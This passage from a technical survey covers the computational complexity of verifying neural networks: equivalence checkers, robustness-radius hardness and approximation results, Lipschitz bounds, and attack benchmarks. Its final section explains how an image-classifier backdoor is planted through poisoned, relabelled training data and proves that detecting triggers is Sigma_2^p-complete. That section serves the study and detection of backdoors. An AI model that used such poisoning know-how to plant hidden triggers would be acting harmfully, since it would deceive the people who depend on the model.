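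*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent verifier that searches a ball around one given input, so it does not address global robustness, despite its name. "ε-global" means that its bounds come within $\varepsilon$ of the true minimum over that ball. The tool encodes a ReLU without a 0/1 variable by writing the weighted sum plus bias as $p-q$ with $p,q\ge0$ and $pq=0$, so that $p$ is the node's value. Any solution of these constraints is an actual run of the network, so it gives a valid upper bound on the minimum. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a single copy of the network, the time to compute such bounds grew polynomially, while mixed-integer solving times grew exponentially with the number of 0/1 variables.

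### Equivalence checkers

The tool NNEquiv, from Teuber and colleagues' 2021 paper, passes sets of inputs through the first network and splits a set whenever a ReLU is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. It then passes each resulting piece through the second network. If the networks are similar, their ReLUs split the inputs along almost the same hyperplanes. These near-duplicate splits can double the work and produce extremely thin pieces on which linear programming solvers become numerically unreliable.

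In tests, NNEquiv compared the original ACAS Xu networks, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU nodes each, with retrained or smaller versions. On four ε-equivalence tasks with $\varepsilon=0.05$, NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds, while MILPEquiv, an earlier tool based on mixed-integer programming, reached the three-hour timeout on three of them. On digit images of 8 by 8 pixels, however, MILPEquiv was faster in four cases out of five. NNEquiv found far more counterexamples to equivalence, 890 in 900 two-minute attempts against 305 for MILPEquiv.

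Tools that compute approximate bounds have a different problem with two copies. Suppose that a verifier can show only that a network's output lies between 0 and 1. Comparing the network with an identical copy then gives a difference between −1 and 1, although the true difference is 0. Differential verification avoids this loss by bounding the difference between corresponding nodes at every layer, starting from 0 at the inputs. The 2024 tool VeryDiff combines this idea with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of directions with bounded coefficients. Teuber and colleagues compared it with earlier tools on pairs in which the second network is a pruned version of the first:

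| Task | Tool | Equivalence proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε-equivalence | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 |
| MNIST, ε-equivalence | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 |

α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, found more counterexamples on MNIST, which the authors attribute to its built-in adversarial attacks. They also expect VeryDiff's advantage to shrink as the weights of the two networks move further apart.

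Tracking differences slowed VeryDiff down for top-1 equivalence. Suppose the lead of one class over another differs by at most $\Delta$ between the two networks. If the first network chooses a class, its lead is at least 0, so its lead in the second network is at least $-\Delta$, which does not rule out a change of class. The confidence threshold in δ-top-1 equivalence makes the bound on differences useful, because a softmax confidence of at least $\delta$ implies a lead of at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$ over every other class. For $\delta=0.9$, this lead is about 2.2, so the second network agrees whenever $\Delta$ is smaller than that.

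VeryDiff proved 77 instances of δ-top-1 equivalence on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. These proofs covered boxes measured in standard deviations of the input data, whereas earlier work on equivalence had mostly covered small neighbourhoods of individual data points. The guarantees for three networks were still very weak, because both tools could prove agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least $1-10^{-7}$.

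## The smallest adversarial perturbation: exact values and approximations

Robustness around one input also has a numerical version. An engineer may want to know how far an image $x_0$ has to change before the network gives it a different class. This distance is the robustness radius $r$. If the network gives $x_0$ class $j$, and $N_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$ on input $x$, then

$$r=\inf\{\,\|x-x_0\| \;:\; N_i(x)>N_j(x)\ \text{for some } i\neq j\,\},$$

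where inf means the greatest lower bound. If no input anywhere gets a different class, $r$ is infinite. Distances are in the maximum norm unless the text names another norm.

One can ask whether $r$ is at most a given number $k$, whether it is exactly $k$, what its value is, and what its value is up to some factor. Deciding whether $r$ is exactly $k$ and computing $r$ are both harder than NP under standard assumptions, but below the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Approximating $r$ is NP-hard even within very large factors.

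### Ties between classes

The definition uses a greatest lower bound because a nearest misclassified input may not exist. For example, a network with one input $x$ that gives class 1 the score $1$ and class 2 the score $x$ assigns class 2 to every $x>1$. For the starting point $x_0=0$, this means $r=1$, but the scores tie at $x=1$, so no input at distance exactly 1 is assigned class 2.

Counting a tie as a change of class can alter the radius much more than this. For example, the scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$ are both zero for all $x$ between 1 and 5. At $x_0=0$, the radius is 5 under the definition above and 1 if ties count. ReLU networks can be constant over regions, so two verifiers with different conventions can correctly report different radii for the same network.

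### Is the radius at most k?

This question is in NP. A certificate names a rival class $i$ and an activation pattern. The pattern's linear constraints describe a convex region $P$ of inputs, and on $P$ the difference $N_i-N_j$ is a linear function plus a constant. The checker solves two linear programs:

1. Does $P$ contain a point $y$ with $N_i(y)>N_j(y)$, at any distance from $x_0$?
2. Does $P$ contain a point $x$ within distance $k$ of $x_0$ with $N_i(x)\ge N_j(x)$?

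If both answers are yes, then $r\le k$, because every point on the line segment from $x$ to $y$ except $x$ has $N_i>N_j$, and these points come arbitrarily close to $x$. Conversely, if $r\le k$, some class and pattern pass both checks, because there are only finitely many to choose from. For the Euclidean norm, the second check becomes a convex quadratic program, which is also solvable in polynomial time. The Euclidean radius can be irrational, but its square is rational.

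The argument that proved global robustness hard also shows that this question is NP-hard. For a 3-CNF formula $\varphi$ with $m$ clauses, let the two classes have scores $M_\varphi$ and $m-\tfrac12$, and let every coordinate of the unperturbed input be $\tfrac12$. Then $r\le\tfrac12$ exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved NP-completeness for finite-precision inputs, such as 8-bit images or arrays of floating-point numbers. In that setting, if any misclassified input exists, there is a nearest one, and that input can serve as the certificate. Their result covers the maximum norm and the other usual norms.

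### Is the radius exactly k?

The radius $r$ is exactly $k$ if $r\le k$ and not $r<k$. The condition $r<k$ means that some input at a distance less than $k$ gets another class. Checking this is a reachability problem, so it is in NP. Deciding whether $r=k$ therefore combines an NP problem ($r\le k$) with a coNP problem ($r\ge k$) and is in DP.

A derivation from the CNF network shows that it is also DP-hard. Every DP problem reduces to the question whether, of two given 3-CNF formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$, the first is satisfiable and the second is not, because 3-SAT is NP-complete. Let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have separate variables, with inputs $z$ and $w$. Add one more input $u$. Using the indicators of the two formulas, whose largest value is 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 otherwise, give the two classes the scores

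$$u+I_\varphi(z)+2I_\psi(w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4.$$

Start from $u=0$ with all other inputs at $\tfrac12$, where the first score is 0. The class changes as soon as $u>4-I_\varphi(z)-2I_\psi(w)$. Moving $z$ and $w$ to satisfying assignments costs only $\tfrac12$ in the maximum norm, so the distance depends only on how far $u$ must go:

| $\varphi$ satisfiable | $\psi$ satisfiable | Radius |
|---|---|---|
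| no | no | 4 |
| yes | no | 3 |
| no | yes | 2 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

The radius is 3 exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable and $\psi$ is not. Deciding whether $r = k$ is therefore DP-complete for the maximum norm, so the problem is in neither NP nor coNP unless NP = coNP.

### Computing the radius

An algorithm with an NP oracle can find $r$ by bisection. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the practical version, in which an exact solver such as Reluplex answers each query. The theoretical version needs a limit on the number of queries, which the number of digits in $r$ provides.

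For the right class and activation pattern, $r$ is the optimum of a linear program with rational coefficients. The bound that completed the proof of membership in NP therefore applies here too: $r$ is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most $B$ bits, where $B$ is polynomial in the size of the network and $x_0$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Ask whether $r\le 2^B$. If not, $r$ is infinite.
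2. Halve the interval from 0 to $2^B$ repeatedly until its length is below $2^{-2B}$. This takes about $3B$ queries.
3. Find the only fraction in the interval whose denominator is at most $2^B$. There cannot be two, because different fractions $p/q$ and $p'/q'$ are at least $1/(qq')$ apart. The continued-fraction method finds it in polynomial time.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) use a similar bound in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For a network with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and a description of $N$ bits, they show that some box intersects every full-dimensional linear region and can be described with numbers of at most $4d^2(d+1)(N+1)$ bits. Such bounds are far too large to be useful in practice, but they are polynomial.

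A second derivation shows that the polynomial number of queries is more than an artefact of bisection. Let $\varphi$ have the variables $a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}$, and read an assignment as a binary number in which $a_i$ is the digit worth $2^i$. With $\alpha_{a_i}$ the literal values inside the CNF network, use the scores

$$u+2^nI_\varphi(z)+\sum_i 2^i\alpha_{a_i}(z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{n+1}.$$

Rounding an input $z$ to 0/1 values never lowers the first score, so only Boolean assignments matter. If $v$ is the largest number that a satisfying assignment encodes in binary, the radius is $2^n-v$. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, the radius is $2^n+1$. For example, if $n=3$ and the radius $r$ is 3, then $v=5$, which is 101 in binary, so the assignment makes $a_0$ and $a_2$ true and $a_1$ false.

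The radius thus encodes the largest satisfying assignment. Krentel proved in 1988 that finding this assignment is complete for the functions that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can compute, and that a logarithmic number of oracle queries is not enough unless P = NP. Both results also hold for computing the radius.

### Why minimality does not reach the second level

An algorithm can check whether the nearest adversarial input is at distance $k$ by asking the oracle two separate questions: whether some misclassified input $x$ is at distance $k$, and whether any misclassified input $x'$ is closer. The statement appears to need two alternating quantifiers, since it says that there is an $x$ such that no $x'$ is both misclassified and closer. But the "for all" part depends on $x$ only through its distance, which the question fixes at $k$. No such separation is known for the question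 of whether some patch forces class $j$ on every image, where the "for all" part depends on the entire patch.

The same holds for any yes-or-no question that is easy to answer once $r$ is known, such as whether $r$ is smaller for one image than for another. A polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can answer such a question, so the question lies in both $\Sigma_2^p$ and $\Pi_2^p$. If it were complete for either class, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the problems that such algorithms can solve.

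### The set-cover theorem

Most users would be satisfied with a lower bound on $r$ that is always within a factor of 2. Call $r'$ an $\alpha$-approximation of $r$ if $r/\alpha\le r'\le r$. Weng and colleagues observe that approximating $r$ from below is as hard as approximating it from above, because multiplying $r'$ by $\alpha$ gives an upper bound at most $\alpha$ times too large.

They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the radius within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes in all coordinates. The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $n$ grows. The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every element $1,\dots,n$. Earlier work had shown that set cover is NP-hard to approximate within this factor.

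Suppose the list contains $d$ sets. The network has one input $u_j$ per set, and the starting point is $u=0$. It computes

$$t_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j-1+\tfrac1d)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac1d-u_j),\qquad v_i=\max_{j:\,i\in S_j}t_j,\qquad F=\min_i v_i,$$

and the class changes when $F>0$. The value $t_j$ is positive only if $u_j>1-\tfrac1d$. The value $v_i$ is positive if this holds for at least one set that contains element $i$, and $F$ is positive if it holds for every element. The cheapest way to change the class is therefore to raise the inputs of a smallest cover just above $1-\tfrac1d$ and leave the others at 0. If a smallest cover has $t$ sets, then $r=(1-\tfrac1d)\,t$. With the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, a smallest cover has two sets, so $r=\tfrac43$.

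In the theorem, $n$ is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements. The network also needs nodes for the sets, the maxima and the minima. If a network for $n$ elements has $n^a$ neurons in total, the proof rules out a factor of about $1/a$ times the logarithm of that total, which is still logarithmic but has a smaller constant.

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption, states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$. Under this hypothesis, Weng and colleagues show that, for some fixed constant $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm running in time $2^{o(n^c)}$ can achieve the factor $(1-o(1))\ln n$.

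### A much larger gap

A factor of $\ln n$ is modest: for a million neurons it is about 14. A simple derivation from the CNF network rules out far larger factors. Add an input $u$ to the indicator of a formula $\varphi$, choose a large number $K$, and use the scores

$$I_\varphi(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u-K+\tfrac12)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12.$$

The starting input has $u=0$ and every $z_a=\tfrac12$. If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, moving $z$ to a satisfying assignment changes the class, so $r\le\tfrac12$. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, the class changes only when $u$ exceeds $K$, so $r=K$. An algorithm that approximated $r$ within any factor below $2K$ would distinguish the two cases and so decide 3-SAT.

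Since $K$ is written in binary, setting $K=2^p$ adds only about $p$ bits to one bias. For any fixed $\epsilon>0$, letting $p$ be a large enough power of the number of neurons rules out a polynomial-time approximation within a factor of $2^{N^{1-\epsilon}}$, where $N$ is the size of the network, unless P = NP. Large weights are not necessary, because a chain of $p$ nodes that each double the previous value also produces $2^p$. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the perturbation needed to reach a satisfying assignment of $n$ variables has size up to $n/2$, so the gap shrinks only from $2K$ to $2K/n$.

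This argument lets $u$ move arbitrarily far, but pixel values are bounded. In 8-bit images they are multiples of 1/255 between 0 and 1, so any finite radius in the maximum norm is between 1/255 and 1. An algorithm that always answers 1/255 is therefore within a factor of 255 whenever some image gets another class. The construction can be adapted to show that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a smaller factor, unless P = NP. The adapted version rescales the inputs $z$ so that a satisfying assignment, if one exists, is one pixel step from the starting image, and it lets $u$ change the class only when $u$ goes from 0 to 1. The radius is then 1/255 if $\varphi$ is satisfiable and 1 if not.

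The gap is also large for 0/1 inputs, where the $\ell_1$ distance counts flipped bits. To show this, we replace $u$ with $K$ inputs that must all flip together, and add one input that must flip before a satisfying assignment counts, so that the all-zero start is safe. The radius is then at most $n+1$ if the formula is satisfiable and $K$ if it is not. If $K$ is a high power of $n$, the ratio is nearly as large as the total number of inputs, which is the largest ratio possible.

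The set-cover theorem adds a hardness result for monotone networks, in which raising an input never lowers $F$. The gap construction is not monotone, because it depends on literals that change in opposite directions. In the maximum norm, the radius of a monotone network is easy to find, because raising all inputs by the same amount is the best possible attack, and bisection on that amount gives $r$. In the $\ell_1$ norm, where each raised input adds to the size of the perturbation, the theorem shows that the radius is hard to approximate even for these networks.

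### Lipschitz constants and maxima

Many methods bound the radius through a Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which an output changes. Let $g_i=N_j-N_i$ be the lead of class $j$ over class $i$. If $g_i$ changes by at most $L_i$ per unit of distance, class $i$ cannot overtake within distance $g_i(x_0)/L_i$, so

$$r\ \ge\ \min_{i\ne j}\ \frac{g_i(x_0)}{L_i}.$$

This bound can be very weak. The lead $1-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$ stays at 1 until $x=100$ and reaches 0 at $x=100.1$, so the true radius around $x_0=0$ is 100.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the formula guarantees a radius of only 0.1.

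In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant to within a factor of order $N^{1-c}$ for the $\ell_1$ and maximum norms. Here $N$ is the encoding size of the network and $c$ is any positive constant. They reduce from the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them.

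Their hardness theorem covers networks with a single output and does not require general position, but their exact algorithm, LipMIP, does. A network is in general position, roughly, when the surfaces on which its nodes switch between active and inactive do not meet in unusual ways, such as three lines through one point in the plane. Almost every choice of weights gives a network in general position.

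Froese and colleagues report that earlier work had already shown that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. The proof starts from a network for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes that output through one more ReLU. The new network has Lipschitz constant 0 if the original output is never positive, and a larger constant otherwise. An algorithm with any multiplicative guarantee must answer exactly 0 in the first case.

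The exponential gap does not depend on a special property of the number 0, since it also appears when the Lipschitz constant is never zero. The function $u+K\,I_\varphi(z)$, built from the indicator $I_\varphi$, has Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, and at least $2K$ if $\varphi$ is satisfiable, because the indicator then rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $\tfrac12$.

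Froese and colleagues build a network with a single hidden layer from a graph whose vertices are coloured with $q$ colours. Finding $q$ vertices, one of each colour, all connected to each other is NP-hard. The network has one input per colour. Each vertex gets a positive integer, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. For each colour, a function with narrow spikes rises to 1 when the input equals the number of a vertex of that colour. For each pair of colours, a similar function rises to 1 when the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of an edge's two vertices. Each spike takes three ReLUs. The output is the sum of all $T=q+q(q-1)/2$ functions, and its maximum is $T$ if the required vertices exist and at most $T-1$ if they do not.

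Froese and colleagues then add one input that moves all the others together. If the required vertices exist, all $T$ functions can increase at once, and the Lipschitz constant is at least $8T^2$. Otherwise, at every point, at least one function is flat, and the constant is at most $8T^2-8$. Computing the constant exactly is therefore NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, in every $\ell_p$ norm. The two bounds are so close for large $T$ that this proof does not rule out approximating the constant within 1 percent.

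The same graph network can also be used to derive an exponential gap for the radius with one hidden layer. Its output is $C(x)$, the scores are $C(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u-K)$ and $T-\tfrac12$, and the starting point is the origin, where $C=0$. If the required vertices exist, the radius is at most the largest vertex number, which grows no faster than the cube of the number of vertices. If they don't, $C$ is at most $T-1$, so $u$ must exceed $K+\tfrac12$.

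Approximating the maximum output over a polyhedron within any factor is likewise NP-hard with one hidden layer, since it requires deciding whether the maximum is positive. Froese and colleagues relate this question to zonotopes, the sets described in connection with VeryDiff. In a one-hidden-layer network without biases, the nodes with positive output weights define a zonotope $Z^+$, and those with negative output weights define a zonotope $Z^-$. The output at $x$ is the farthest extent of $Z^+$ in direction $x$ minus that of $Z^-$. It is positive for some $x$ exactly when some part of $Z^+$ lies outside $Z^-$. Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-complete, so this purely geometric step is already hard for tools that use zonotopes to bound a network's values.

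### Certified bounds that hold on one side

A fast algorithm can still compute correct lower bounds on $r$, since 0 is always one. The theorems rule out a guarantee, over all networks, of how close such an algorithm's bound is to $r$. If P ≠ NP, any sound polynomial-time method applied to the gap network certifies a radius of at most $\tfrac12$ for some unsatisfiable formulas, although the true radius is $K$. Any polynomial-time attack also misses the nearby adversarial input for some satisfiable formulas.

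Fast-Lin, one of the two algorithms of Weng and colleagues, shows how such a bound arises. Given a ball around $x_0$, it first bounds the weighted sum plus bias $y$ at every node by an interval $[l,h]$. If $l\ge0$ or $h\le0$, the ReLU is linear on the interval. Otherwise the algorithm encloses it between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{h}{h-l}\,y\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \le\ \frac{h}{h-l}\,(y-l).$$

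For $l=-1$ and $h=1$, these lines are $y/2$ and $(y+1)/2$. Substituting the lines layer by layer gives a linear lower bound on the lead of the correct class, and its minimum over the ball has a simple formula. If the minimum is positive, no input in the ball changes class. The computation takes about as much work as a few matrix multiplications per layer, but each enclosed ReLU adds some error. The companion algorithm, Fast-Lip, bounds a local Lipschitz constant instead.

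Weng and colleagues compared these lower bounds with exact distances from Reluplex and with the distances that an attack found, averaged over 100 test images with random target classes. In the maximum norm, the results for Fast-Lin were:

| Dataset and network | Certified radius | Exact radius | Attack distance | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 nodes | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
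| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 nodes | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 nodes | 0.0222 | infeasible | 0.1484 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 nodes | 0.0082 | infeasible | 0.1303 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 nodes | 0.0013 | infeasible | 0.0218 | 16 |

On the two small networks, the certified radius was between a third and a half of the exact one. On the larger networks, the exact radius lies between the two bounds, so each bound is off by at most the factor in the last column. These figures date from 2018, and later verifiers compute tighter bounds.

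Jordan and Dimakis ran a similar comparison for Lipschitz constants, using LipMIP to compute the exact values. On small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average. Fast-Lip took about 2 milliseconds and overestimated the constant by 63 percent, while a linear programming relaxation took 0.2 seconds and overestimated it by 39 percent. LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, overestimated it by 114 percent. On networks trained on synthetic data, LipSDP's overestimate was only 39 percent, compared with 388 percent for Fast-Lip and 362 percent for the linear programming relaxation. A method that gives a good bound on one family of networks may therefore give a poor one on another.

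Some methods can detect when a one-sided bound is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, then use the dual problem to test whether the bound equals the true value. They describe the programs as intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

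### Attacks compared with exact distances

Attacks err in the opposite direction from certified bounds. Any adversarial example is at least as far away as the nearest one, so an attack can only overestimate $r$. Marro and Lombardi measured the size of this error because they wanted to use attacks to estimate robustness, as their Counter-Attack defence does while a classifier is in use. An attack that always overestimated the distance by 10 percent would be good enough for this purpose, because a user could correct for it.

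They drew about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three network architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with pruning and an extra loss term that makes ReLUs easier to verify. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On each image they ran six attacks, plus simple random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. The exact solver MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, then searched for the nearest adversarial example in the maximum norm. The attacks and the solver together took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

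| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images after removing solver crashes | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Further cases excluded because the solver did not prove an optimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |
| Mean overestimate, thorough attacks | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Mean overestimate, faster attacks | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Thorough attacks within 1/255 of the exact distance | 79.81% | 98.40% |

The percentages are averages over the nine combinations of architecture and training. The faster attack settings took only about eight hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card, and on CIFAR-10 they did slightly better than the thorough ones. The errors were also predictable, since a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained on average more than 99 percent of the variance in the exact distances. A pool of three attacks explained nearly as much on MNIST, but only 93.5 percent with the thorough settings on CIFAR-10.

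Marro and Lombardi published the adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100, which lets developers compare new attacks with exact distances. The comparison covers only inputs on which MIPVerify finished. Exact search was hardest on the excluded inputs, so the attacks may have been less accurate there, but nobody can check this without exact distances. The averages also come from particular trained networks and are weak evidence about the worst case. An attack whose distances are 4 percent too high on average can still be far off on a single image, so correcting that image's distance by the average error would not give a certified radius.

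The solver could handle only small networks, which limited their accuracy. With ordinary training, they classified between 48 and 56 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Jordan and Dimakis expect exact measurements to remain infeasible for networks with millions of parameters. For such networks, the only limit on the error is the gap between the size of the perturbation an attack finds and a certified lower bound. In the 2018 comparison, that gap grew from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 16 as the networks grew.

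## Backdoor triggers and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy

A backdoored classifier behaves normally on ordinary images but assigns almost any image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to one class, the target. An attacker can plant a backdoor by stamping the trigger on some of the training images and changing their labels to the target. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced this attack on MNIST, using a 4-by-4-pixel white square in one corner as the trigger. The network assigned 99.90 percent of stamped test images to the target class. Its accuracy on unstamped images was 98.54 percent, compared with 98.88 percent for a clean network, so a buyer who measures only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

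Searching for a trigger involves two kinds of unknowns, the pattern and the images it must work on. Deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can compute the robustness radius.

### The trigger question

Wurm defines the problem as follows. An instance consists of a ReLU network $N$, a set $I$ of input coordinates called the patch, a finite list $G$ of permitted pixel values, linear constraints that describe an input region $A$, and a target class $j$. The question is whether

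$$\exists\,\tau\in G^I\ \ \forall\,x\in A:\quad N\text{ assigns class } j\text{ to } x[I\mapsto\tau],$$

where $x[I\mapsto\tau]$ is the input $x$ with its patch coordinates overwritten by $\tau$. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller index wins.

This definition differs from the everyday notion of a backdoor. By this definition, a network that assigns class $j$ to every image has a trigger, although nobody planted one. Conversely, the MNIST backdoor above doesn't qualify, because it misses 0.1 percent of the test images and the definition allows no misses. The region $A$ also usually contains many inputs besides natural images, such as random noise.

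*Attack of the Tails* (2020) uses another definition, in which the user has two networks $f$ and $g$ and must decide whether some input $x\in[0,1]^n$ gives $f(x)\ne g(x)$. The paper proves this problem NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT. The problem is the complement of network equivalence on a box, so it stays at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, but this definition requires a clean network to compare with.

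### How a second quantifier raises the level

A proposed trigger is a short list of pixel values, but checking it requires proving that the network assigns class $j$ to every image that carries it. This problem is coNP-complete, so the trigger alone is not an NP certificate. A checker with an NP oracle can verify the trigger with one call.

In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) prove that the quantifier and oracle descriptions of $\Sigma_2^p$ are equivalent. The standard complete problem for this class is to decide whether $\exists u\,\forall v\,\psi(u,v)$ is true, where $\psi$ is a Boolean formula and $u$ and $v$ are lists of Boolean variables.

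### Sontag's theorem and the membership lemma

The variables in a network question are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, so the definition of $\Sigma_2^p$ does not apply to them directly. Sontag's theorem, from *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985), connects the hierarchy to sentences about real numbers that consist of a fixed number $k$ of alternating quantifier blocks, followed by a Boolean combination of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. Deciding whether such a sentence is true is complete for $\Sigma_k^p$ if the first quantifier is "exists" and for $\Pi_k^p$ if it is "for all".

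Part of the idea dates back to Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), who showed in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* that each quantifier can range over a suitable finite set of rationals instead of all real numbers without changing whether the sentence is true. Their decision procedure allows any number of quantifier alternations and uses memory exponential in the length of the sentence. Fixing the number of alternations brings the problem down to a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

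Wurm's membership lemma translates networks into such sentences. A ReLU node with weighted sum plus bias $z$ and value $y$ contributes the condition

$$(z\ge0\ \wedge\ y=z)\ \vee\ (z\le0\ \wedge\ y=0).$$

The conjunction $\Gamma(x,\bar y)$ of these conditions is true exactly when $\bar y$ lists the node values on input $x$, and its length is linear in the size of the network. The extra variables $\bar y$ also need quantifiers, but these do not add an alternation. We can rewrite "there is an $x$ such that …" as "there are $x$ and $\bar y$ such that $\Gamma(x,\bar y)$ and …", and "for all $x$, …" as "for all $x$ and $\bar y$, if $\Gamma(x,\bar y)$ then …". Both translations are correct because each input has exactly one list of node values.

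Take a network with a patch pixel $p$, another pixel $x$ and one node $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-p)$, where class 1 scores $y$ and class 2 scores $\tfrac12$. With pixels between 0 and 1, the statement that class 2 has a trigger becomes

$$\exists p\ \forall x\,\forall y:\ 0\le p\le1\ \wedge\ \big[\,0\le x\le1\wedge\Gamma(p,x,y)\ \rightarrow\ y<\tfrac12\,\big].$$

It has two blocks, so the theorem places it in $\Sigma_2^p$. The sentence is true, since any $p$ above $\tfrac12$ works.

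The lemma requires the activation functions to be piecewise linear with finitely many pieces and the weights to be fixed. If the quantifiers range over weights, $\Gamma$ contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear.

### The prefix gives only an upper bound

A question with two alternating quantifiers can still be easier than the second level. Arora and Barak give the example of deciding whether the largest independent set in a graph (a set of vertices with no edges between them) has exactly $k$ vertices. This can be written as "there is an independent set $S$ of size $k$ such that every independent set $S'$ has at most $k$ vertices". The condition on $S'$ does not depend on $S$, so the question splits into an NP part and a coNP part and lies in DP, like the question whether the robustness radius is exactly $k$.

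Small changes to the trigger question also lower its complexity, as the definitions show:

- **The patch covers the whole image.** Nothing is left for the "for all" to range over, and the question is whether some image with permitted pixel values gets class $j$. This is NP-complete.
- **The patch has a fixed number of pixels.** There are then only polynomially many triggers, and a certificate for the answer "no" can list one counterexample for each. The question is coNP-complete.
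- **The trigger has to work only on a given list of images.** A certificate consists of one activation pattern per image, and a single linear program checks whether one trigger fits all of them. For triggers from a finite alphabet, the trigger itself is the certificate. The question is NP-complete.

The bound in the second case can be large in practice. A 3-by-3 patch of black-or-white pixels allows 512 possible triggers, but with 256 grey levels it allows $256^9$, or about $4.7\times10^{21}$. The third case matters because practical scanners work with lists of images.

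### The completeness proof

Wurm's theorem states that trigger detection with a finite alphabet is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The source is a single-author preprint dated 25 September 2026, so the proof needs checking. It is short enough to check step by step, and the steps hold.

For membership, the machine guesses $\tau$, which has polynomial length because $G$ is a finite list in the input. It then uses an NP oracle to answer the remaining universal question about a network.

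For hardness, start from a statement $\exists u\,\forall v\,\psi(u,v)$ in which $\psi$ is an "or" of clauses, each of which is an "and" of three literals. Deciding such statements is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The reduction has four steps:

1. Negate $\psi$. By De Morgan's laws, the result $\varphi$ is a 3-CNF formula with some number $m$ of clauses. The statement is true exactly when some assignment to $u$ makes $\varphi$ unsatisfiable, whatever $v$ is.
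2. Build the CNF network $M_\varphi$.
3. Give class 1 the score $M_\varphi$ and class 2 the constant score $m-\tfrac12$. The target is class 2.
4. Let the patch consist of the inputs for the $u$-variables, let the alphabet be $\{0,1\}$, and place no constraints on the other inputs.

If an assignment to $u$ makes $\varphi$ unsatisfiable, it can serve as the trigger. Rounding the remaining inputs to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false, and the CNF network's output is at most the number of clauses the rounded input satisfies. The score of class 1 is therefore at most $m-1$ on every input, so class 2 always wins.

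Now suppose a trigger $\tau$ exists. Since its values are 0 and 1, it encodes an assignment to $u$. If some $v$ satisfied $\varphi$ together with this assignment, class 1 would score $m$ on the corresponding input and win, so $\tau$ would not be a trigger. So no such $v$ exists, and the original statement is true. Ties do not affect the argument, because class 1 scores either $m$ or at most $m-1$.

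### A worked example

Take the statement "there is a $u$ such that for all $v$: ($u$ and $v$) or ($u$ and not $v$)". It is true, because $u=1$ makes one of the two clauses true for either value of $v$. Its negated formula is

$$\varphi=(\neg u\vee\neg u\vee\neg v)\wedge(\neg u\vee\neg u\vee v),$$

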